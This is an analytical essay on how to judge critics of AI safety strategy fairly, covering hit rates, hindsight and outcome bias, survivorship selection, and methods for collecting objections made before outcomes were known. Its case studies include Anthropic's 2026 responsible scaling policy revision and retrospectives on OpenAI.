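# Counting the objections that failed: how to credit critics of AI safety strategy fairly

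## What a list of vindicated critics leaves out

People who work on AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. The researchers, funders and companies among them make strategic decisions about how to reduce the risk, such as whether to found a laboratory, whom to fund and what policy to adopt. Somebody nearly always objects. If the decision later goes badly, people look back for the critics who opposed it and tend to trust them more from then on. To judge whether the critics deserve that trust, people would need to count all the objections raised at the time, including those that turned out to be wrong, but hardly anyone does.

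A recent case shows the problem. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published policy that ties further AI development or release to safety measures. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that pledge.

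Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it the same day in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In the comments, one critic recalled that about three years earlier he and others had wanted the field to press governments to slow AI directly, but most of the effort went into company commitments. Someone who had argued against him conceded that the critic's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine". Another commenter called it "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would push Anthropic to abandon things like this. Karnofsky, however, wrote that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that he thought this counted even more heavily against movements for an immediate pause than against RSPs.

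Suppose the critics have the better of this. What would a reader need to know before trusting them more on the next decision?

A list of vindicated critics leaves out whether they made their objections at the time. Some people did put objections in writing early. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, a post from when the policies were new, predicted that the framework would be "negative by default" and proposed building on established risk management instead. But even after checking when every critic on the list objected, a reader wouldn't know how many other objections people made to RSPs, or how those turned out. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that no other company would copy Anthropic, for example, was wrong, since Williams and Freund count 11 that have adopted similar frameworks. People who made that prediction are unlikely to bring it up in 2026.

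### The denominator and the hit rate

A contemporaneous objection is a reason against a decision that somebody stated before its outcome was known. All the contemporaneous objections to a decision, whatever became of them, make up its denominator. Some of them will have proved right by now and some wrong, and these are the resolved ones. Others are still open, or concern something that never came up. The hit rate is the share of resolved objections that proved right:

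hit rate = right ÷ (right + wrong)

Ten vindicated objections could come from a total of 40 that have since been resolved, a hit rate of 25 per cent, or from a total of 200, a hit rate of 5 per cent. The list of vindicated critics would be the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the list cannot tell what the hit rate was. Someone who acted on every objection would have been wrong three times out of four in the first case and nineteen times out of twenty in the second.

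When a decision draws many objections, at least one is likely to come true by luck. If 40 objections each have a 5 per cent chance of coming true, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real objections to the same decision overlap a good deal, which lowers this figure, but a lucky success is still likely with a fair amount of overlap. Almost any decision that attracts enough argument will have a vindicated critic, so the existence of one is weak evidence that anyone foresaw anything.

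Warnings with a low hit rate can still be useful. If they concern a catastrophe and take little effort to check, they may be well worth having even when only one in twenty is right. But readers need to know the hit rate.

Nobody appears to have published a count of both the failed and the successful objections to any decision in AI safety strategy, though there are retrospectives and long comment threads about who was right. The counts for OpenAI and RSPs later in this report are therefore small and illustrative. They show how to do the arithmetic, but they cannot establish how often critics of AI safety strategy are right.

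### What the critic did the rest of the time

So far the count covers the objections to a decision, whoever made them. To judge one critic, a reader needs to know how that person responded to many decisions, including those they didn't comment on. There are four possibilities for each decision. The table uses invented numbers for a critic who lived through 100 decisions and objected to 40.

| | Decision turned out badly | Decision turned out well |
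|---|---|---|
| Critic objected | 10 (vindicated objections) | 30 (mistaken objections) |
| Critic stayed silent | 10 (missed failures) | 50 (decisions rightly left alone) |

People who write retrospectives report the top left cell because they start from something that went wrong and ask who warned of it. The other three cells seldom come up. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in passing, in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy decision that turned out well. That habit alone is enough to leave the right-hand column empty.

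The top right cell holds the false alarms, which let a reader work out the critic's hit rate, here 10 out of 40. The bottom left would show how much went wrong that the critic didn't object to, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on the critic for warnings. The bottom right would show whether the critic can tell good decisions from bad ones or just objects a lot.

The bottom row can reverse the verdict. In the table, 20 of the 100 decisions turned out badly, so a person who objected at random would have had a hit rate of about 20 per cent. The critic managed 25, which is slightly better than chance. Now keep the top row as it is and suppose that 50 of the 60 decisions in the bottom row turned out badly instead of 10. Then 60 of the 100 went badly, and a random objector would have scored 60 per cent. The critic's hit rate is still 25, but an objection from this critic has become a sign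 that the decision will probably turn out *well*. (The likelihood ratio, which compares how often a critic objects to bad decisions and to good ones, captures this in one number, and it matters most for critics who object to everything.)

The bottom row is also the hardest to fill in, because someone who said nothing about a decision may have approved of it, never heard of it, or been too busy to comment.

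Unlike the hit rate, the table credits the critic whenever the decision turned out badly, whatever the critic's reason was. Somebody who warned in 2023 that an RSP would bankrupt Anthropic deserves no credit for the end of the pause pledge, so a proper count has to compare the stated reason with what happened.

### Judging old objections when the outcome is known

Even if somebody has collected all the objections, the person judging them already knows how things turned out. Psychologists have studied two ways this knowledge distorts judgement.

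Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as having been more likely than it seemed beforehand. People mostly do not notice that they have this bias, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) includes that lack of awareness in its definition.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the paper, describes the original experiment, which dates from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, a final sentence presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. Students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2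 per cent among those who read that the British had won. That was the widest gap in the experiment; the average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This barely helped, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. Telling someone assessing old objections to disregard what happened next is therefore probably not much of a safeguard.

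Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought were relevant. In the Gurkha passage, they read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read no outcome rated the relevance of this sentence at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the British won rated it at 5.78. Hindsight presumably has a similar effect on someone who rereads the 2023 RSP debate today. Objections that a company could revise its promises will seem more important than the rest, though in 2023 it was much less clear which objections mattered.

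The same effect can distort critics' own memories. Fischhoff describes a related study in which people estimated, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they believed had happened. A critic can therefore sincerely but wrongly remember having been sure all along.

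FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work in Fischhoff's famous 1975 paper. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed, in 2024 and 2025. That is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect. The case for counting failed objections doesn't depend on the effect, because the arithmetic of the 40 and the 200 holds even for an unbiased judge.

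Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the person judging it knows everything the decision-maker knew. It differs from hindsight bias, which concerns how likely the outcome seemed, because it can appear even when the person judging is told the odds.

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate a set of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. His physician decides to operate. When the operation succeeded, the students rated the decision at 0.85 on average. When the man died, they rated the same decision, with the same odds, at −0.05. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether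 the outcome should count, and seven said no, although all seven had let it affect their ratings.

Twenty students is a small sample, but this result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect. Part of the increase may come from a change in design. Baron and Hershey had shown each student both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, whereas Aiyer and colleagues compared separate groups. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two biases as independent effects. If they are, guarding against one would not protect against the other.

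Anthropic's 2023 pledge in the RSP may have been worth making even if it had a fair chance of failing, and calling the decision foolish only because the pledge did not last would be outcome bias. But Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad outcome is legitimate evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders did not sit in on Anthropic's deliberations, so they can reasonably treat the end of the pledge as some evidence that making it was a mistake.

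### Who objected, and where

OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies that matter most in what follows. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the story, gave money to OpenAI in its early years. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older objections use the older name. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

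Much of the written argument took place on two public forums. LessWrong hosts discussion of reasoning and the risks from AI. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many people write on both, and Karnofsky's defence of the new policy appeared on both.

Many critics were insiders, and sometimes they were arguing with friends. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy. He worked on the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His most persistent critic in the comments described many conversations with Anthropic employees about what the policy committed them to.

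Some commentators came from outside the field, such as Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she explained the old policy in plain terms, saying that if Anthropic believed its tools had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". People in her position mostly speak to journalists and legislators and rarely post on LessWrong, so a count of objections based on the two forums would leave most of them out.

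## Why mistaken objections drop out of retrospectives

Most of the objections that people posted on LessWrong or the EA Forum years ago are still there, but the ones that turned out wrong are very hard to come across. This happens in several small steps, and nobody has to be dishonest.

### Where an objection gets lost

Critics are usually the first to stop mentioning their failed objections. They can keep linking for years to a warning that came true, but they have little reason to write about one that didn't, and sometimes they forget it altogether. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) is a recent history of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, by Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. While writing the second part, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo went back to a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT to discuss criticism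 of the AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks because he was afraid that the field would alienate OpenAI. LessWrong doesn't show who cast a vote, so nobody else could have discovered this.

Some critics do admit they were wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews revisits a 2015 article he wrote for Vox, in which he worried that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from the global poor and from animals. He now says he was plainly wrong. But he was a journalist with a well-known article to retract. Nobody would expect a retraction from people who made the same objection in a comment thread or over lunch.

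Other people stop linking to a failed objection too, since a writer who wants support for a claim will cite the warning that came true. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argued that the world was "vilifying OpenAI too much" and that this probably made an AI catastrophe harder to avoid. Ngo now holds nearly the opposite view, that the field was far too slow to criticise the company. Which view is right is still open to dispute, but a reader who started from Ngo's history would be unlikely to find the 2023 post.

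Retrospectives nearly always start from something that went wrong. People even write them about disasters that haven't happened. *Imagine AGI killed us all in three years*, a post on the EA Forum, asks readers to suppose that a future model has killed everyone and then to name "the biggest, most obvious mistakes we made". Working backwards from a disaster is a sensible way to plan, but it is a badly skewed way to find old objections, because it turns up only the warnings that pointed towards that disaster. If a critic had said that a new laboratory would waste its donors' money and produce nothing, and the laboratory went on to produce something dangerous, this method would miss the objection. Decisions that went well get no retrospective, like the policies in Baron and Hershey's remark about commissions of inquiry, so the objections to them never come up.

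A retrospective can also make a failed objection look correct by grouping it with a different one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao on how OpenAI came to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to use ten thousand chips at once. By Hao's account, many researchers doubted that this would work, and some argued that a more gradual approach would be more measured and predictable. henryaj's summary is that Amodei pushed for scaling "even while others were skeptical". But the researchers who doubted that scaling would work were wrong, and henryaj's complaint is that it helped to start a race. Because "skeptical" covers both groups, a mistaken forecast about engineering reads like foresight about danger.

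Objections that were vague from the start are even easier to reinterpret. "This will end badly" fits any bad outcome, and a reader who knows what happened will supply the detail the critic left out.

### A hundred critics and five calls

Survivorship selection occurs when people remember the critics who proved right and forget the others. It can make some critics look impressive even if nobody has any foresight.

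Suppose 100 critics each make five calls about whether a decision will turn out badly. Each call is independent and has an even chance of being right. A given critic has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right, so about three of the 100 will have perfect records by luck. Those three will still have only an even chance of being right on a sixth call.

The problem gets worse if critics choose which calls to mention. Only about three of the 100 will have been wrong on every call, so the other 97 can each cite at least one correct warning. If they all mention only their successes, a reader sees 97 vindicated critics, even though half of the 500 calls were wrong.

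Real critics differ from these in two ways. They read one another and often make the same call, so lucky records come in clusters. Some critics also presumably have real skill. Suppose that ten of the 100 are right 80 per cent of the time and the other 90 are guessing. About three of the skilled critics will get all five calls right (0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33), and so will about three of the guessers. A perfect record then raises the chance that a critic is skilled from one in ten to about one in two. A reader can work this out only by knowing how many critics there were to begin with.

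The same selection affects people who bet *on* an idea. Matthews recalls meeting Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at a conference in 2015. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Askell shapes the personality of its Claude models, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Matthews adds that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. If some of the others made equally bold bets that failed, they are probably the ones he has forgotten. He does point to a case study of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation sometimes went badly wrong. Even so, he says he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI much more than he did.

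### Seventeen interviews about mistakes

An interviewer can ask people about things they would never post. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) did this in interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They included Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical research grants. They also included Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Holly Elmore, who ran the American side of Pause AI, a movement that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

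McLean asked about the first human-level AI, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one and which research would help most. His fifth question was whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes.

Nine respondents thought the field relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Six said it communicated badly with outsiders. Concern about AI safety had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five respondents thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Four complained that people in the field deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. Three said the field had neglected the public and government policy, and three said campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

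McLean acknowledges several limits to his interviews. He changed the questions slightly along the way, and people understood them differently. He chose participants for their seniority and varied opinions and backgrounds, but also because they were easy to reach, and everyone he asked already took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, though many participants criticised it. "Nine people" means at least nine, because not every subject came up in every interview. One commenter added that the sample leaned towards AI companies, Open Philanthropy and people close to them.

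The main difficulty with using the fifth question to count objections, though, is that it collects opinions held in 2023 and 2024 about decisions made years before. The five people who regretted the founding of the three companies may have opposed it at the time, welcomed it, or not yet been working on AI. Ngo told McLean in February 2024 that AI safety was too "structurally power-seeking", and nobody could have guessed from that interview that he had once downvoted a post like Shimi's.

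A complaint can also be fair now but have been wrong when the decision was made. Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that, when MIRI did most of it, researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He said empirical research looked very good in 2024 and much less good three or four years before. If he is right, someone who told MIRI in 2020 to drop theory for experiments gave poor advice, even though nine people later said something similar.

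McLean wasn't trying to collect objections for later scoring, but his interviews recorded a few, and they have become more useful with age because some of the decisions they discuss were still open at the time. Hubinger thought that Conjecture, an AI safety company, was doing outreach badly by arguing against responsible scaling policies for not going far enough. His objection is dated and was made during the campaign, and it looks different since Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026. Of the three people who opposed campaigning for a pause, McLean names only Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, so only her objection can be traced to a person.

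### What contradictory complaints can show

A commenter on *Big Picture AI Safety* noticed that the list of mistakes "comes in two halves each complaining about the other". In one half, people want the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and not to campaign for a pause. In the other, they want it to be more independent, further from the leading companies and keener on policy. The commenter granted that these aren't strict opposites, but guessed that many of the people complaining had each other in mind.

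If two objections contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without waiting for the outcome. The number of failed objections is therefore at least the number of contradictory pairs, provided no objection is counted in more than one pair. If 40 resolved objections include six such pairs, at least six are wrong, and the hit rate is at most 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent.

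But McLean's interviews contain hardly any contradictions of this kind. Four people thought some voices were too extreme or weird. They meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who is very confident that things will go wrong, and Pause AI's protests. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, thought people were too scared of phrases like "AI might take over". Both complaints can be true, since Yudkowsky may be too extreme while most researchers are too timid. The same speaker can even be too extreme for legislators and too timid for protesters. The complaints conflict only if they are about the same speaker, audience and time, and then both may be wrong, because the tone may have been about right.

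Other claims avoid contradicting each other because they are hedged. The five people who disliked the three companies' existence thought it was *probably* bad. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded the training organisation BlueDot Impact, thought OpenAI's existence *may* be positive overall, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention to AI. Both statements can be true. Besides, three companies can do harm as a group even if one of them does some good.

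The complaints about a pause come closest to a strict contradiction. Three people thought it was bad to campaign for a pause, and a fourth favoured one. If all four meant the same campaign, at least one of them was wrong. But someone could want a pause and still think that campaigning for it would backfire. So contradictions prove at most one complaint on the whole list wrong, and possibly none. This is a poor guide to how many were wrong, because most mistaken objections have no exact opposite on the list.

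### Four retrospectives

The table gives counts for four retrospectives from 2026 to show whether their writers left out failed objections. The four are Ngo's two parts, henryaj's post, and the second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026). This last piece lists reasons why the AI safety plans of 2024 now look worse, and its author wrote it very quickly for a writing residency.

The table covers only objections made at the time, including objections to working on AI risk at all, and excludes readers' comments. The second column has the objections the writer credits. The third has those the writer treats as mistaken, or that the writer's own account shows were mistaken. The last column has the mistaken objections to decisions the writer regrets, because these would lower the hit rate of the critics who look good in the retrospective.

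| Retrospective | Credited | Failed | Failed objections to decisions the writer regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What just happened?*, first part | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, introduction and history | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| *Have we already lost?*, second part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| henryaj | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In his first part, Ngo credits the early rationalists, the community around LessWrong, for objecting to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) "open". By AGI he means AI that can generalise about as well as people. The three failed objections came from Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars; Karnofsky, who discounted MIRI's arguments for years partly because few impressive experts endorsed them; and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who argued in 2017 against giving MIRI much money because its research had little support among AI researchers.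 Ngo also mocks Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, for what he said about the limits of language models, but that was a claim about technology, not an objection to anybody's decision, so it would count only under a looser rule.

In the second part, Ngo credits Scott Alexander, Ben Hoffman and Shimi for early posts about OpenAI and the field's attitude to the AI companies, and Yudkowsky for a critique of one research method. The failed objection came from Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. By his own later account, he doubted that training on human feedback would turn a language model into a good chatbot, because it seemed too easy. The table omits Ngo's downvote because a vote doesn't include a reason.

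*Have we already lost?* lists five things that went wrong, including the weakness of voluntary company commitments, but credits no critics. henryaj credits the OpenAI researchers who wanted to scale more gradually. In henryaj's account, the people whose objections failed are Matthews and the researchers who doubted that GPT-3 would work.

The four retrospectives contain six credited objections and six failed ones, so these writers do report failures. But four of the failed objections, those of Ng, Karnofsky, Dewey and Matthews, come from people who doubted the danger or doubted MIRI, and their mistakes help the writer's case. The other two predicted that a technique would not work, and neither Ngo nor henryaj presents them as a critic's mistake. None of the retrospectives mentions anyone who wrongly warned that OpenAI or its funders would cause some particular harm, though such people very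 likely existed. Four retrospectives by three writers are a tiny sample, and another judge would classify some of the objections differently.

Wei Dai, an early member of the LessWrong community, made a similar complaint in the comments on *What just happened?*. He said that Ngo dwells on the eight years in which Karnofsky was wrong about AGI, but doesn't mention that MIRI planned for a comparable time to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that the comment was getting at something important, but that Dai was probably overstating how much of MIRI's strategy this plan described.

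Ngo also objects to things the field is doing now. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to him on LessWrong, lists among them trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI. These objections are worth recording now, while it is still unclear whether he is right.

### When nobody is getting the credit

None of these writers promised to compare critics fairly, and there is a good case that they didn't need to. An engineer investigating why a plane's wing failed has no duty to list every passenger who was worried about the engines.

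*Have we already lost?* is a retrospective of this kind. The author helped write the original blog post proposing responsible scaling policies, and now thinks voluntary commitments seem unlikely to hold, because most other companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's and Anthropic then loosened its own. That argument depends on what the companies did, not on who predicted it, so leaving out the failed objections does no harm.

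Leaving out mistaken objections starts to matter when a writer moves from explaining what happened to saying whom to trust. Ngo does this when he argues that MIRI's foresight about AGI was strong evidence of deep understanding, and that any funder willing to take risks should therefore have funded it "to excess". This is an argument from MIRI's track record, so MIRI's mistakes belong in it, and Dai's comment directly challenges it. The same goes for Matthews when he decides to trust a whole community more because its members were right about AI.

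Failed objections can matter even to a reader who only wants to know why things happened as they did. A reader who sees only the warning that came true may not understand why sensible people ignored it. Those people may have received it along with thirty others, most of them wrong, and had no good way to tell which one to act on.

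## Collecting the objections made before the outcome was known

Retrospectives leave out most failed objections, so anyone counting them has to go back to the original arguments. Most of the mistakes that can spoil a count happen at this stage, before anyone has judged the objections.

### Choosing the decisions

The collector should choose decisions by how important they looked when people made them. Suppose ten decisions drew ten objections each. Three of the decisions went badly, and three of the objections to each of those proved right. All the other objections proved wrong. Counting only the objections to the three failures gives 9 right out of 30, or 30 per cent, while counting the objections to all ten decisions gives 9 out of 100, or 9 per cent.

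A collector can judge how important a decision looked at the time from the size of the grant, the number of comments in the first week and the press coverage. The collector could take a funder's ten largest grants in a given year, or every safety policy that the leading AI companies published that year. A list drawn up by a fixed rule is better than a list of famous failures, even if half of it yields little. Famous failures offer more material because people have argued about them for years, while some large grants may have drawn no objections at all. But if every decision on the list went badly, the collector has probably picked them with the outcome in mind. The founding of OpenAI and the adoption of RSPs come close to failing this test, since people still discuss both largely because of what happened later.

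### Fixing the dates

The opening date is usually easy to set. For example, Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its RSP into effect on 19 September 2023. The closing date is harder to choose. A late one, such as the day before the revision of February 2026, includes critics who took their time or learned from watching the policy in use. An early one, perhaps a year after the announcement, excludes people who could already see how the policy was working out.

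Some people see the outcome coming much sooner than others. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. An employee who predicted in late 2025 that the pledge would be dropped therefore showed little foresight. The collector can allow for this by noting the date of each objection and whether the critic worked at the company, and calculating the hit rate for two or three closing dates. If the successful objections cluster in the last few months, the closing date is too late.

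The date of a thread can also mislead, because people may add comments much later. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the LessWrong announcement thread from 2023, one commenter says that the policy doesn't strictly require pausing. The commenter also mentions the commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, so the comment was written at least eight months after the policy came out.

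### Searching

The collector should name the places to search before starting. The obvious ones are announcement threads and their replies, the pages where funders explain their grants, press coverage and organised debates. The main choice is then whether to search them by keyword or read them from beginning to end. One person can search far more material by keyword, but the collector picks the keywords knowing what happened. Searching for "pause" and "revise" will find people who thought Anthropic would go back on its pledge, but may well miss someone who thought the policy would overload the company's safety staff with paperwork.

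Reading to the end also turns up corrections. One commenter accused Anthropic of ignoring a threshold in its own RSP, and later added a note, dated 15 October, saying this was wrong. The policy was ambiguous, but it hadn't committed Anthropic to what the commenter thought. Few failed objections are as easy to classify, but a keyword search could easily return the accusation without the note.

Replies matter for the same reason. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and in 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, a critic wrote that the latest policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4. Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, answered "This is false" and named two thresholds in the policy. He may or may not be right, but a collector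 who read only the accusation wouldn't know that anybody disputed it.

If nearly every objection in a collection proved right, the search for objections was almost certainly flawed. People object to the same decision for many different reasons, so it would be very surprising if nearly all of them had foreseen what happened. A milder warning sign is that all the objections concern the one feature that later failed.

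### Recording silence

To judge a single critic, a reader also needs to know which decisions that critic did not object to. The collector can list likely commenters in advance, such as everyone who wrote about the previous two company policies, and then record whether each one objected, approved, or made no statement in the places searched.

A long list of critics takes a lot of work. A short list of well-known critics is quicker, but it favours people who comment on everything. With either list, it is a mistake to treat silence as approval. A collector who hardly ever uses the third label has probably made this mistake.

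### Who should do the collecting

It is safer to have two people who disagree about the outcome search for objections separately in the same places, since each has a reason to find what the other would overlook. One neutral person would be quick and consistent, but such a person is hard to find because AI safety is a small field and nearly everyone who knows where to look has taken a side.

Their lists also give a rough estimate of how many objections both collectors missed. Suppose one finds 30 objections, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second collector found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 per cent. If that collector also found 60 per cent of all objections, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40. Together they found 36, so they missed about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that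 all objections are equally easy to find. In practice both people will find the famous posts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 40 is better treated as a minimum. If only five objections appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 144, probably because the two collectors had different ideas of what counts as an objection.

### Did Yudkowsky call the policy empty?

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP. He asked people to update, and not to keep being surprised that "Eliezer was right to call it empty". He also asked them to count only final outcomes, and not to declare his cynicism mistaken on hearing a promise that nobody had yet had to keep. That request is reasonable, because an objection can't be scored until it is resolved, but it doesn't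 help anyone find out what he said in 2023 or 2024.

In a LessWrong thread in April 2026, one commenter tried to find out. The commenter wanted to update in Yudkowsky's favour, but first wanted to read the place where he had called the policy empty. The search covered his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his posts on X and the publications of MIRI, with Claude helping. It turned up several things that came close:

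- a passage in the book about companies that don't want to miss out on the money;
- a post on X that called failing to keep testing an AI as it grows a less dignified way to die, and asked for "any takers besides Anthropic";
- a comment on Anthropic's safety research that was sceptical of its accuracy but encouraged people to go on looking for early signs of danger;
- a MIRI newsletter from April 2024 with plans to examine the limitations of RSPs.

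None of these called the policy empty. The commenter thought some of them implied it was insufficient, but considered that a different claim. A vegan diet, for example, is grossly insufficient to end animal suffering but isn't empty. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's claim was probably "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction", and promised to retract this if anyone could supply a link.

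Nobody did, but someone replied that Yudkowsky had "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind" in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at LessOnline 2024, a gathering of LessWrong users, and that many of those present could probably confirm it. The searcher doubted that most readers could do much with this. The person who replied had a conflict of interest, and people's memories of conversations from two years ago are unreliable. Nobody had the exact prediction, Yudkowsky's level of confidence in it, or the other predictions needed to give him an overall score.

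The witness found this attitude weird, and thought that saying something loudly and clearly in front of 30 or more people was about as close to a public prediction as one usually gets. One person's testimony might not be much evidence, but asking two or three of the others what they remembered would provide quite a bit.

The searcher then set different standards for two claims. The first is that Yudkowsky never believed in the policy. The searcher accepted his word for this, because most beliefs never get written down and it is polite to let people describe their own past. The second is that he is a great forecaster who deserves status and trust. For this the searcher wanted clear predictions written in advance, but would also accept having heard the prediction in person or a report someone made at the time. By this standard, people who heard the prediction in person should update, and most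 others shouldn't update much. The searcher would also give weight to several separate recollections, while warning that ten witnesses usually remember ten slightly different versions, but no second witness came forward in the thread. By the end, both of them thought they were close to agreement.

The second standard is the right one for counting objections, and the searcher's last complaint is the most important. If nobody knows what else Yudkowsky predicted at LessOnline, he could have been right once out of two predictions or once out of twenty. This matters in his case because *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. But the witness had a good point about the other people in the room. Somebody could have spent an afternoon writing to five of them separately to ask what they remembered,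 preferably without mentioning the word "empty".

The searcher contrasted Yudkowsky with Mikhail Samin, who published a post on 29 November 2025 arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. Samin can link to it and say "I told you so." But he wrote it more than two years after the first RSP, so a count with an early closing date would exclude him too.

### Did anyone say the thresholds were too vague?

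The same thread contained a similar request. Anthropic had said that the capability levels in its policy turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". One commenter joked that people had warned the company of this at the beginning, and that it had answered "we will know it when we see it". Another commenter asked for "receipts". The best would come from critics who had proposed clearer criteria that still look good, or who had predicted that Anthropic would lose the ability to rule out a threshold long before it could show that a model had crossed it. The person asking knew of no examples and thought that probably nobody had done either.

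One possible example of an earlier objection came from inside Anthropic. In a conversation among the company's leaders, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had said that the tests and thresholds were surprisingly hard to work out, and that there was a big range in which nobody knows whether a model is safe. But Kaplan was describing a problem that Anthropic had already met, so this is hardly a prediction. The commenter who had made the joke admitted that the objection was "something I thought in my head", but was sure that someone had said it publicly at some point. This commenter also rejected the idea that critics should have to propose better criteria, saying that was the job of the people building the technology.

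The commenter was right that someone had said it well before the revision. On LessWrong, aysja wrote that the evidence about a model's danger was "almost inevitably going to be quite ambiguous" and that the policy had no clear red lines. If a test gave an alarming result, one of Anthropic's first steps would be to ask whether the test had been too cautious. aysja doubted that the company would stop without unequivocal evidence. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* had made the related point in 2023 that "we don't know" counts as a failure in risk management, and that ruling out a risk confidently takes a deep understanding of the system.

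Neither text proposes clearer thresholds, but aysja's comes close to the second kind of receipt. An objection can count even if the critic doesn't offer a better plan. Aysja's text was on the same website as the thread, yet nobody in the thread linked to it, so asking people what they remember is evidently a poor substitute for reading the old threads. The request was also for objections that had held up well, which is a good way to find impressive critics but not to count all the objections made.

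### Four kinds of dated record

A dated record is evidence from before the outcome that a person made a given objection. The best kind is a bet or a market with written terms, then a public text, then a report a witness wrote at the time. A later recollection is weaker than all of these and, strictly speaking, isn't a dated record.

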